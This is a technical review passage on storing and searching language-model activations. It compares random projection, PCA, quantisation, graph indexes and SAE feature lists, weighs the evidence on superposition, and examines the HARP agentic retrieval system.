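If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, the direction for December has a cosine of 0.87 with those for November and January. Suppose the circle's radius is 10% of an activation's length. A direction query for December then gives 10% of that length on December tokens and 8.7% on January tokens. The typical error at k = 512 is 4.4%, so the query cannot separate the two months on a single token. It can still distinguish December from June, for which it gives −10%. Using both coordinates of the circle helps somewhat, since neighbouring months are then 5.2% of the activation's length apart.

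Prieto and colleagues distinguish two reasons such shapes form. In their word networks, the circle of months reflected which months occurred together in the text. In other cases, a network represents a continuous quantity because the task requires calculating with it. They trained a network to give the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities was used only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others, but a map of the country still appeared in the network's internal vectors.

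They then replaced everything except the two map coordinates with its average, and accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%. A neighbour query in a space like this would return geographically nearby cities.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) more seriously challenges the idea that each direction has one meaning. He found a vector that, when added to a model's activations, steers the model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one.

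These vectors were specially constructed, so they may be weak evidence about activations from ordinary text. Hewitt also acknowledges that linear probes work well. But if length can change meaning, an index that rescales all activations to length one may discard information that a plain random projection would keep.

### Neighbours and word associations

Preserving neighbours is useful only if neighbouring activations are similar in a way that matters. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this by comparing models' activations with the same models' word associations. They collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight models, including Gemma 2 9B, using 5,000 common English nouns.

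In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most related to the cue. In free association, it produced any five words in response to the cue. Two cue words counted as similar if they drew similar responses. Schiekiera and colleagues compared these similarities with the cosines between centred activations, and did the same for several other measures of word similarity.

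| Compared with a model's activations | Correlation of similarities | Shared words among 5 nearest | Shared words among 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the other models | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| BERT word vectors | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |

Free association had a correlation of only 0.18, possibly because open-ended answers rarely match and so give a noisy measure of similarity.

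An overlap of 20% means that one of the five nearest words in activation space is also among the five nearest in behaviour. By chance, this would happen for one word in a thousand. Neighbours in activation space are therefore far from arbitrary, but most of them are not among the nearest in behaviour. This makes recovering the exact full-width neighbours an imperfect goal for a search tool. A projection that replaces some of them might lose little that matters, or it might lose the one that is also close in behaviour.

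The results also depended on how the researchers extracted the activations. The forced-choice correlation was about 0.46 when they put the word in the task's instructions, but 0.35 when they averaged its activations over 50 natural sentences. With averaging, agreement peaked about 72% of the way through the layers, compared with about 30% for the other prompts. The 0.35 figure is probably the better guide for an index of ordinary documents, where words appear in natural sentences, although such an index doesn't average over contexts.

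None of these figures directly compares activations with human judgments. According to Schiekiera and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models' word associations often overlap with human ones but also differ systematically. The evidence therefore links activations to human similarity judgments only through the models' behaviour, which matches both only partly.

### Where superposition occurs

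The activations in the running example come from the residual stream. An index could instead store the activations of MLP neurons, the hidden units that each MLP computes before adding its output to the stream. If each neuron had its own meaning, finding a feature would only require looking up one coordinate, and a random projection would mix features that were already separate.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that MLP layers probably use superposition to represent more features than they have neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the same view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They describe each neuron as contributing to several features depending on the context, and study the unwanted connections this creates in a one-layer transformer.

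Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least for well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which fits the finding in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that noise builds up when a network computes with superposed features over several layers. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that correcting the errors in the neurons probably wouldn't be worthwhile. As evidence, Linsefors cites results from VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

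Other recent work also suggests that neurons are simpler than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

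*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This low rate is compatible with superposition, which also predicts that features sharing a neuron seldom occur together. The consistent outputs are stronger evidence for Linsefors's view than the low rate is.

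Activations may become less sparse in absolute terms as models grow. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. The larger number makes the neurons harder to study, though it doesn't show that any of them combine unrelated features.

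Toy models have not settled the question either. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a toy model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and traces its performance gain to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran the most direct test of error correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If a model computes with superposed features, it should suppress small disturbances but respond more strongly to those along feature directions. They rotated early activations in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, towards different directions and measured how much a late layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but the response grew beyond a certain angle. They compared this angle for single directions and for mixtures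 of two.

An exponent p summarises the results. At p = 2, a mixture of directions needs no larger rotation than a single direction, apart from differences in sensitivity, and the model can favour at most d directions. Superposition requires the model to favour more than d, which requires p above 2. Random directions and principal components gave a p of about 2, while directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave about 2.3. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a rotation about 5% larger than either direction alone. This effect is small, but it appeared in all six models.

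This weakens Linsefors's argument that error correction is not worthwhile, although the experiment disturbed the residual stream and does not show that the neurons themselves are in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the existing evidence for superposition as indirect, and say they cannot confirm feature-specific error correction without knowing the true features. SAE directions also gave exponents above 2, but lower than those from contrasting prompts. In a toy model with known features, the exponent fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones, so the SAE exponents may be lower because SAE directions are less accurate estimates of the true features.

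The same experiment is also relevant to distance. If models respond more strongly to changes along feature directions than to equally large changes along random ones, two stored activations can be equally far from a query even though the model's later layers would respond more strongly to one difference than to the other. A random projection preserves the equal distances, so it does not capture this difference in response.

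## Experiments that project activations at random

Most researchers who have projected activations at random wanted a smaller classifier or a more efficient way to train one model on another's activations. They measured how well a trained model performed with the projected vectors, which is an easier test than a search. Researchers who work with text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to represent whole passages, have counted how many neighbours are lost when the vectors are shortened, but they used methods other than random projection.

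### Classifying projected activations

In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) fine-tuned three networks on classification tasks and froze them. They then multiplied the final-layer activations by a Gaussian matrix and trained a linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the full activations and on the top principal components. The table shows the strongest compression they tried for each network.

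| Network and task | Dimensions | Full width | Random projection | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of image | 2,048 to 128 | 82.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of image | 768 to 64 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| BERT, 3 relations between sentences | 768 to 64 | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% |

The experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Even so, random projection clearly reduced accuracy only slightly.

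These tasks suit projection unusually well. Fine-tuning pulls the activations of each class together and pushes different classes apart, so the classes remain separate even if projection introduces a sizeable error. The classifier also learns from labelled examples after the projection, so it can use whichever direction in the projected space works best, whereas a direction query has to use the projection of a direction chosen beforehand.

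Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov acknowledge that they tested only final layers, and only tasks with fewer classes than dimensions. They suggest that language models, which choose from a huge vocabulary, may need more dimensions. They write that neighbourhoods "appear undisturbed" after projection, but they judged this from two-dimensional plots and did not count neighbours.

In the Cal Poly master's thesis *Johnson–Lindenstrauss Projections as Architectural Components in Deep Neural Networks*, Ray (2026) built fixed random projections into networks, including image classifiers and language models. How much compression a network tolerated depended strongly on where the projection was placed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, the final layer needed only 5–10 of its 256–512 dimensions, while intermediate layers needed about 50.

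The figure for the final layer probably reflects the task more than the activations, because the centres of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. An index of intermediate activations is closer to the second case. A network trained with a projection in place can also adapt to it, whereas the stored activations of a finished model are fixed.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions in concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named concepts such as "yellow belly" and classify it from those scores alone. They replaced the named concepts with random directions and trained a linear classifier on the resulting scores. On CIFAR-100, named concepts from several sources did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. As they added more random directions, accuracy approached that of the full activations, and a linear decoder reconstructed those activations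 with less error. Results were similar on three other image datasets.

Another of their experiments shows why we can learn little about any single feature from this accuracy. They used synthetic images of shapes with known colours and textures, and learned the concept directions from images that looked quite different. These directions had an average cosine of 0.47 with the correct ones and identified concepts in the task images 77% of the time. A classifier trained on the faulty scores was still 100% accurate. When Schmalwasser and colleagues instead applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 3% for guessing.

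Those directions were learned, not random, but the problem is the same. A trained classifier can compensate for the error in each score by combining many of them, but a direction query can't because it depends on only one.

### Imitating a larger model's activations

The largest language-model experiment here concerns distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Some forms of distillation also train the student to reproduce the teacher's activations. Because the teacher is wider, this requires a map between the two widths. Developers usually train this map along with the student and then discard it.

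*RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) replaced the learned maps with random matrices of +1 and −1, one for each layer of the student. The matrices reduced the teacher's activations from 2,560 dimensions to 640 for Gemma 3, and from 2,048 to 896 for Qwen 2.5. Each student trained on 40 million tokens of reasoning text. The next table gives average scores on four benchmarks over three random seeds. In the last two rows, the students also imitated the teacher's embeddings and the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks.

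| Model family and activations | Training data | Learned maps | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, residual stream | OpenThoughts | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, residual stream | OpenThoughts | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3, residual stream | SmolTalk | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, residual stream | SmolTalk | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, all activations | SmolTalk | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, all activations | SmolTalk | 30.6% | 28.9% |

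In the residual-stream runs, the averages differ by at most 0.13 points, and the random matrices reduced the number of trainable parameters by 6–8%. However, many of the scores are close to chance. MMLU and GPQA offer four answers per question, so random guessing would average 25%. Every student scored between 24% and 26% on GPQA, and every Gemma student scored below 25% on MMLU. If the students learned little that these benchmarks measure, a poor projection would hardly lower their scores.

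Random projections caused the largest drop on one of the few results clearly above chance. When Qwen students imitated all activations, those with learned maps scored 30.9% on MMLU and those with random projections scored 25.2%. When they imitated only the residual stream, the scores were 32.4% and 31.6%, so random projection does not always lower scores this much.

The comparison also changes more than whether the projection is learned or random. The learned projections increase the dimension of the student's activations to match the teacher's, whereas the random ones reduce the dimension of the teacher's. Only the students with random projections used a scheme that adjusted the weight of each training goal over time. Either difference could have made random projection look better or worse than it is.

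Swift and Psounis calculate that, with 99% probability, their projection to 640 dimensions changes every squared distance among 40,000 points by at most 49%. They count one point for each training sequence, but the student imitates an activation for every token. For 40 million points, the same formula gives a limit of 67%. The typical error is much smaller, at 5.6%.

Swift and Psounis compared the trained students with their teachers using RSA and CKA, the measures of representational similarity discussed earlier. For Gemma, the average RSA score over matched layers was 0.51 with random projection and 0.47 with learned maps. For Qwen, it was about 0.85 with both methods. These scores measure how closely the students came to resemble their teachers, but not whether projection preserved the neighbours of the teacher's activations. Swift and Psounis did not run a search.

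### Superposition after a random matrix

None of these experiments tests whether individual features survive projection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with a toy model in which activations are sparse sums of feature directions plus noise. As before, multiplying by a matrix R changes the feature directions from F to RF but leaves the feature strengths unchanged. The noise becomes different noise. In this sense, multiplication by a random matrix preserves superposition. But this holds for every projected dimension k, even k = 1, so it does not imply that anyone can recover the features. Recovery depends on whether k is large enough for the number of active features.

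Heap and colleagues also tested when an SAE recovers known features. They generated data from a set of feature directions, with only a few features active at a time, and trained SAEs with different penalties for using many features at once. To measure recovery, they took each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any SAE direction and averaged these values. Recovery was nearly perfect for a middle range of penalties, which they call a "Goldilocks zone", if the SAE had enough features to represent all the true ones.

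They could run this test only on the original data, because once they had passed the data through a small random network with a ReLU, there were no known feature directions to compare with. They instead measured how few features an SAE needed to reconstruct the network's outputs. The SAEs needed almost as few for Gaussian noise as for superposed data, so an SAE that reconstructs vectors from a few features has not necessarily found the original features.

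Their main experiment raises a similar concern about real models. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and they scored how well the explanation identified the tokens where the feature was active. In many settings the trained and random models scored about the same, although features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Good explanations from an SAE trained on projected activations would therefore not be enough to show that the projection had preserved the original features.

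A purely linear projection makes the test easier than a random network does, because a researcher who knows the original directions can project them too and compare them directly with the directions the SAE finds.

### Lost neighbours in text embeddings

The best counts of lost neighbours come from text embeddings shortened with PCA. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) embedded 872 sentences from film reviews with several models and counted how many of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest after shortening. One model, Nomic, was trained to put the most useful information in its first coordinates, so for that model they also tested keeping only the first coordinates.

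| Dimensions kept | MiniLM (384), PCA | Nomic (768), PCA | Nomic (768), first coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 72% | 53% | 71% |
| 128 | 63% | 49% | 60% |
| 64 | 51% | 42% | 47% |

MiniLM lost over a quarter of its neighbours when its dimensions were reduced by a third. The Nomic results also show that a projection can keep more neighbours than PCA does. PCA minimises the average loss of squared distance, which large distances dominate, while the ten nearest neighbours depend on small differences between short distances.

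Sentences lost fewer neighbours when their ten nearest were clearly closer than the next twenty. This should also hold for random projection, which keeps two distances in order more reliably when the gap between them is large. Sentences that lay mostly within the retained principal components also lost fewer neighbours. That effect should disappear with random projection, which favours no particular directions.

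Losing neighbours did not always make a search much worse. Loganathan and colleagues ran 300 queries against 5,183 scientific documents embedded with MiniLM. Cutting the vectors from 384 dimensions to 128 changed about 22% of the ten nearest documents, but lowered the retrieval score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 32 dimensions, about half of the nearest documents changed and the score fell by 0.192. The score depends only on documents that people had marked as relevant, and many of the documents lost at 128 dimensions had probably not been marked relevant.

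In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) compared how compression affects search and classification. One of the models they tested, gte-Qwen2, produces vectors of 3,584 numbers, the same width as Gemma 2 9B. They combined shorter vectors with quantisation and reported the best score within each storage limit as a share of the uncompressed score.

| Storage limit | Classification | Retrieval |
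|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1% | 100.0% | 52.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 5.9% |

In the last row, two four-bit numbers were enough for classification, but search almost completely failed. Good classification after projection, as in the experiments with ResNet-50 and BERT, is therefore weak evidence that search would still work.

Moderate shortening harms retrieval much less. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) that keeping only the first 512 dimensions, about 14% of the original number, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. The running example uses the same reduction. According to Kisako and colleagues, Sotaro Takeshita and others showed in 2025 that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions causes only minor losses in retrieval and classification.

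Removing random coordinates resembles a random projection if information is spread evenly over the coordinates. It is riskier for activations with a few enormous coordinates, because the result then depends heavily on whether those are removed. Text embeddings are also an easier case than activations because their developers train them to place texts on similar subjects close together, whereas a language model's residual stream only has to help predict the next token. An index of 26 million activations also contains far more candidates at nearly equal distances than one of 5,183 documents.

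### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how many neighbours of a residual-stream activation remain its neighbours after random projection, or how well a direction query still finds a feature. There may be no published measurement of either. The Gemma 2 collection would suit both measurements.

To test neighbour queries, a researcher could take 10,000 activations from documents outside the index and find the ten exact nearest neighbours of each among the 26 million. This takes about 930 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. The researcher would then repeat the search after projecting the activations to between 128 and 2,048 dimensions, and count how many of the ten true neighbours appear in the first 10 and the first 100 results. The second count matters because re-ranking 100 candidates at full width takes very little computation.

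Several details could distort the result:

- Many of the nearest neighbours will be the same word in nearly the same phrase. These would survive almost any projection, so the researcher should count neighbours with a different word separately.
- Massive activations should be left out, and the rest centred.
- One random matrix makes the same errors throughout the index, so the test needs at least ten matrices for each k.
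- PCA and quantisation should get the same amount of storage. Two bits for each of the 3,584 coordinates take slightly less space than 512 numbers of 16 bits.

Direction queries are harder to test because nobody knows a model's true features. A researcher can plant a feature by adding a chosen direction to a random sample of the stored activations. The researcher then knows which tokens contain the planted feature, and the rest of the activation data is still real.

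The formula for typical inner-product errors predicts what should happen. If the rest of the activation is spread evenly over all directions, a token with the planted feature outranks a token without it with probability

Φ(c√(k/2))

where c is the feature's strength as a share of the activation's length, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Dimensions | Feature at 3% of length | Feature at 10% of length |
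|---|---|---|
| 3,584 (full width) | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 99% |
| 512 | 68% | 95% |
| 128 | 59% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50%. If the measured values match those in the table, a researcher can use the formula to choose k once they know the feature's strength. Results that vary widely between random matrices would suggest that a few dominant directions cause most of the error, and removing those directions before projecting might help. The experiment should also include features planted on as few as 100 tokens, because false matches can outnumber true ones for a rare feature even when the probability in the table is high.

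Unlike real features, planted features occur independently of everything else in the text, so the same test should also include directions for labelled concepts such as legal text, with the full-width search as the baseline.

A last test would train one SAE on the original activations and another on the projected ones, then compare the second SAE's directions with the projected directions of the first by cosine similarity. A perfect match is not a realistic target, because two SAEs trained at full width with different seeds already differ in many features. The chance baseline is also above zero, since the best match for any given direction among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions will have a cosine of about 0.17.

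## How activation indexes are built in practice

The Gemma 2 collection in the running example belongs to a working search system that Balasubramanian and Feizi call HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing). HARP keeps the activations at full width, without random projection, and uses other methods to reduce the resources needed to search them.

### HARP's pipeline

HARP takes its documents from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. It cuts them into chunks of 1,024 tokens and records the activations at a single layer near layer 32. HARP makes several corrections before and during a search.

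It first centres the activations, using an average estimated from 2 million of them. Without centring, the direction that all activations share would bring up generic neighbours. HARP ranks stored activations by inner product, and for this ranking only the centring of the query matters. If x̄ is the average activation, then

⟨q − x̄, x − x̄⟩ = ⟨q − x̄, x⟩ − ⟨q − x̄, x̄⟩

and the last term is the same for every stored activation x. Centring the stored vectors matters later, when HARP averages them to build new directions.

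HARP halves storage by keeping each coordinate in 16 bits instead of 32. Rounding changes a coordinate by at most 0.4%, and the errors mostly cancel in an inner product. If an activation's length is spread evenly over its coordinates, the typical error in the inner product is about 0.003% of the product of the two vectors' lengths, compared with 4.4% for a random projection to 512 dimensions. Balasubramanian and Feizi report no measurable loss from using 16 bits. They give no figures, but this calculation makes their claim plausible.

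The next correction removes the top 10 principal components from each query. These directions account for much of the variation between activations but, according to Balasubramanian and Feizi, carry little content. HARP leaves the stored vectors as they are, because correcting the query is enough. If P is the matrix that removes the ten components, then

⟨Pq, x⟩ = ⟨Pq, Px⟩

for every x. This step may also protect the search from massive activations. If their common direction lies within the ten components, their inner product with the query is close to zero, however long they are.

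HARP can also leave out neighbours whose token is a punctuation mark, a digit or one of a few very common words. Activations of such tokens cluster tightly and can fill the whole list of results.

### Graph indexes and product quantisation

HARP stores its vectors in Milvus, a vector database, and searches them with the DiskANN index. *I/O Optimizations for Graph-Based Disk-Resident Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an index works. The index links each stored vector to a few similar ones, forming a graph. A search starts at one vector, estimates how far each linked vector is from the query, and moves to the closest one it has not yet visited. It keeps a list of the best candidates and stops when it has visited them all.

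Milvus lets each vector link to up to 56 others by default, according to a 2025 conference presentation from SNIA, a data-storage industry association. A search that visits 100 activations therefore compares the query with at most 5,600 vectors instead of 26 million. This cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 4,000, whereas projecting to 512 dimensions cuts the computation per comparison by a factor of seven.

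DiskANN keeps the full vectors and their links on a solid-state drive. In memory, it holds only a short code for each vector, made by product quantisation. For the Gemma 2 activations, this could work as follows:

- Split the 3,584 coordinates into 448 blocks of eight.
- For each block, find 256 typical patterns in a sample of the activations.
- Replace each block of a stored activation with the number of the closest pattern, which takes one byte.

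The code for an activation is then 448 bytes long, a sixteenth of the activation's size at 16 bits per number. When a query arrives, the index computes a table of distances from each of the query's blocks to all 256 patterns, which takes about 0.9 million multiplications. It can then estimate the distance to any stored activation by adding up 448 numbers from the table.

These estimates are rough. *DGAI* (2025), which describes another graph index, notes that the codes lose fine detail within each block. Apache Paimon, an open-source data-storage project, reports in its *Index selection guide* that indexes using product quantisation find 58–74% of the true neighbours. A different method with four-bit codes finds 82–91% of the ten nearest neighbours on three standard test collections.

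DiskANN therefore uses the codes only to choose which vectors to visit, then uses the full vectors to rank the ones it visited. Jayaram Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues (2019) tested DiskANN on a billion image descriptors using a machine with 64 GB of memory. It found the nearest neighbour more than 95% of the time and took under 3 milliseconds per query on average. Earlier methods that used a similar amount of memory found it only about 50% of the time.

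Activations are harder to handle because they are much wider than those descriptors, which have 128 numbers each. DiskANN reads the drive in 4 KB pages, and a Gemma 2 activation takes about 7 KB, so DiskANN must read at least two pages each time it visits one. Li and colleagues found that reading from the drive already accounts for 70–90% of DiskANN's search time on four public datasets.

We don't know how accurate HARP's searches were. Balasubramanian and Feizi say that they divided the vectors into 1,024 clusters and searched 10 of them. Those settings belong to a different kind of index from DiskANN, one that groups the vectors and compares a query only with the closest groups. The HARP paper doesn't report the number of links, the length of the candidate list or the memory limit for the codes, which are among the settings that SNIA lists for DiskANN in Milvus.

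Cluster indexes can handle much larger collections. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that covers about 11 billion chunks of a model's training text and is used to find the sources behind the model's responses. The index stores text embeddings of the chunks rather than activations, and only the queries come from activations. For each query, the system averages the model's activations over a chunk of the response, translates the result into the embedding space, and looks up the closest training chunks. The embeddings would take about 23 TB at 16 bits per value, so the index compresses them with product quantisation.

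### Storing fewer bits or fewer numbers

The table compares ways of storing the 26 million activations. Each error is the typical error in an inner product, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. These figures apply when a random rotation first spreads each activation's length evenly over its coordinates and the rounding levels suit the resulting bell-shaped distribution.

| Method | Storage | Typical error |
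|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 coordinates, 16 bits each | 186 GB | 0.003% |
| All 3,584 coordinates, 4 bits each | 47 GB | 0.2% |
| Random projection to 512 dimensions, 16 bits each | 27 GB | 4.4% |
| All 3,584 coordinates, 2 bits each | 23 GB | 0.6% |
| All 3,584 coordinates, 1 bit each | 12 GB | 1.3% |
| Random projection to 224 dimensions, 16 bits each | 12 GB | 6.7% |

Keeping one bit per coordinate takes less than half the storage of projecting to 512 dimensions and gives less than a third of the error. The legal-text feature from the earlier example is 3% of an activation's length, which is smaller than the projection's typical error but more than twice the typical error of the one-bit codes.

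Quantisation does better than projection because it keeps a rough value for every coordinate, whereas a projection to 512 dimensions keeps precise values for only 512 combinations of coordinates. Most of that precision is wasted, since the projection error is far larger than the rounding error of 16-bit numbers. Rounding the projected numbers coarsely would use the storage better, and some estimators keep only one bit of each.

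Product quantisation with 448 blocks also takes 12 GB. It should be at least as accurate as one bit per coordinate on text similar to the sample used to learn its patterns. The patterns may fit unfamiliar text poorly, a risk that random projection avoids.

An index like DiskANN keeps the full vectors as well as the codes, so it does not save disk space. This hardly matters for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, because 186 GB fits on an ordinary drive. It matters more for all 42 layers or for a billion activations.

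### Removing one concept at a time

A single search mostly returns activations that share the query's strongest features. HARP finds weaker ones with a loop, run by a language-model agent that cannot see the original text:

- It retrieves about ten neighbours of the activation a and looks for a theme in their snippets, such as music.
- It averages the neighbours that fit the theme, usually subtracts the average of some that do not, and scales the result to length one. This gives a concept direction u.
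- It removes that direction from the activation, leaving a′ = a − ⟨a, u⟩u.
- It searches again with a′. If music still dominates the results, the agent tries a better direction or removes a subspace of three to five dimensions. Otherwise it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

In one example, the agent found song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits in a single activation.

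Removing the dominant concept from a query is a way to deal with superposition at query time. That concept then no longer determines the ranking, so activations that share a weaker feature with the query can rank highest. The index stores ordinary activations with all their features mixed together, and no one has to learn a list of features beforehand.

Once HARP has accepted several concepts, it uses a least-squares fit to remove them all together from the original activation. Fitting them together matters when their directions overlap. For two features of strength 1 with a cosine of 0.8, like "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example, the joint fit gives each its correct strength of 1 instead of 1.8.

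The procedure resembles matching pursuit, the feature-recovery method discussed earlier. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) applied matching pursuit to a dictionary of individual stored activations, each labelled with the text it came from. Building the dictionary took about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. In Pythia models, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. In Gemma 2, the harm was substantially greater than with SAEs, so single activations may make poor concept directions in that model. HARP's averages of several activations could be better, but Balasubramanian and Feizi did not compare the two.

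The loop works only if the concept directions are accurate. Suppose the dominant feature has strength 10 and the next one has strength 2. If u has a cosine of 0.95 with the dominant feature's true direction, removing u leaves 3.1 of that feature's strength, which is still more than 2. The cosine has to exceed 0.98 for the remainder to fall below 2.

Search errors make such accuracy harder to reach because they put unrelated activations among the neighbours. With 26 million candidates, the largest chance error is about 5.4 times the typical one, so after projection to 512 dimensions an unrelated activation can score as high as one with a true cosine of 0.24 to the query. With one-bit codes, it can score as high as one with a true cosine of about 0.07. Later rounds of the loop are the most vulnerable because the query by then contains only weaker features, while the stored activations still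 contain their dominant ones, so even good matches have low cosines.

If an index kept only projected vectors, the agent could build a concept direction in 512 dimensions but could not recover the original direction in 3,584. Mapping it back with the transpose of the projection matrix gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is only about 0.38. This vector is too inaccurate to subtract from a full activation or to add to the model's activations to steer its output.

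These problems mostly disappear if the full vectors remain on disk. The compressed index then only has to include the true neighbours among its candidates, because the final ranking and the averages come from the full vectors.

### What HARP's results show about searching

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a published SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

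| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept, all examples (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a named concept, closely related negatives (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing a hidden word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the user gender a model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The detection test used 768 texts, and its concepts included references to JSON, a data format. Only 48 of the texts were closely related negatives, such as code that handles data without using JSON. HARP used its highest score over all tokens in a text, while the oracle received only the average activation. This difference may have put the oracle at a disadvantage.

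The detection scores are not evidence about searching, because HARP built these directions from the agent's minimal-pair sentences and never queried the index. It guessed the user's gender in the same way.

The hidden-word test did use the index, but with only one search per activation and no loop. Each method made 200 guesses, ten for each word, so the seven-point gap between HARP and the oracle could be partly due to chance. A language model judged whether wrong guesses were close enough in meaning to count. Knowing the topic of the snippets is often enough to make such a guess, so a less accurate index might have done nearly as well.

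Only the concept-discovery test used the whole loop. Each method named five main concepts in the average activation of each passage, using 200 summaries of US congressional bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages. Language-model judges rated how well the answers covered the content. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times that of the SAE and 1.6 times that of the oracle. The oracle restated an earlier answer in 24–31% of its later answers, compared with less than about 10% for HARP.

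HARP at first did badly on the bills because its index contained too little legal text, so no stored activation was close to the bills' subjects. Adding a small set of other legal documents restored strong performance, though Balasubramanian and Feizi do not report the scores before and after. Storing the activations more precisely could not have fixed this failure, so saving storage by holding fewer documents may lose more than saving it by reducing precision.

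All the experiments used Gemma 2 9B or versions of it. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not vary the precision of the index, or test the loop without centring or without removing the top components. The results show that a full-width search can be useful, but not how accurate it needs to be. Speed may not be the main constraint, because each agent step in concept discovery probably takes longer than a search.

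### Lists of active features

An index can store SAE features instead of activations. For each feature, it keeps a list of the tokens where the feature is active, along with the feature's strength on each. This is an inverted list, the structure text search engines use to find every page containing a word.

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) builds such an index for text embeddings, keeping up to 32 of the most active features per passage in one version and 128 in another. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) also uses SAEs to turn embeddings into sparse codes for more efficient retrieval. In *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), searches with embeddings reconstructed from SAE features worked nearly as well as searches with the originals. All three papers studied embeddings of whole texts, so these results may not carry over to single-token activations.

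The SAE that Balasubramanian and Feizi used as a baseline has about 131,000 features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. For the Gemma 2 collection, lists of the tokens on which each feature is active would hold 2.3 billion entries. Each entry would need four bytes for the token's number and two for the feature's strength, so the lists would take about 14 GB, slightly more than one bit per activation coordinate.

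Finding a feature then requires reading only one list, which has about 17,500 entries on average. The search avoids the false alarms caused by projection error. A neighbour query combines the lists of all the query's active features. This means reading at least 1.5 million entries for a typical query, and more if its features are common.

Computing the features with this SAE takes 470 million multiplications per activation. Doing this for the whole collection takes as much computation as about 131,000 exact searches at full width. The SAE must also be trained beforehand.

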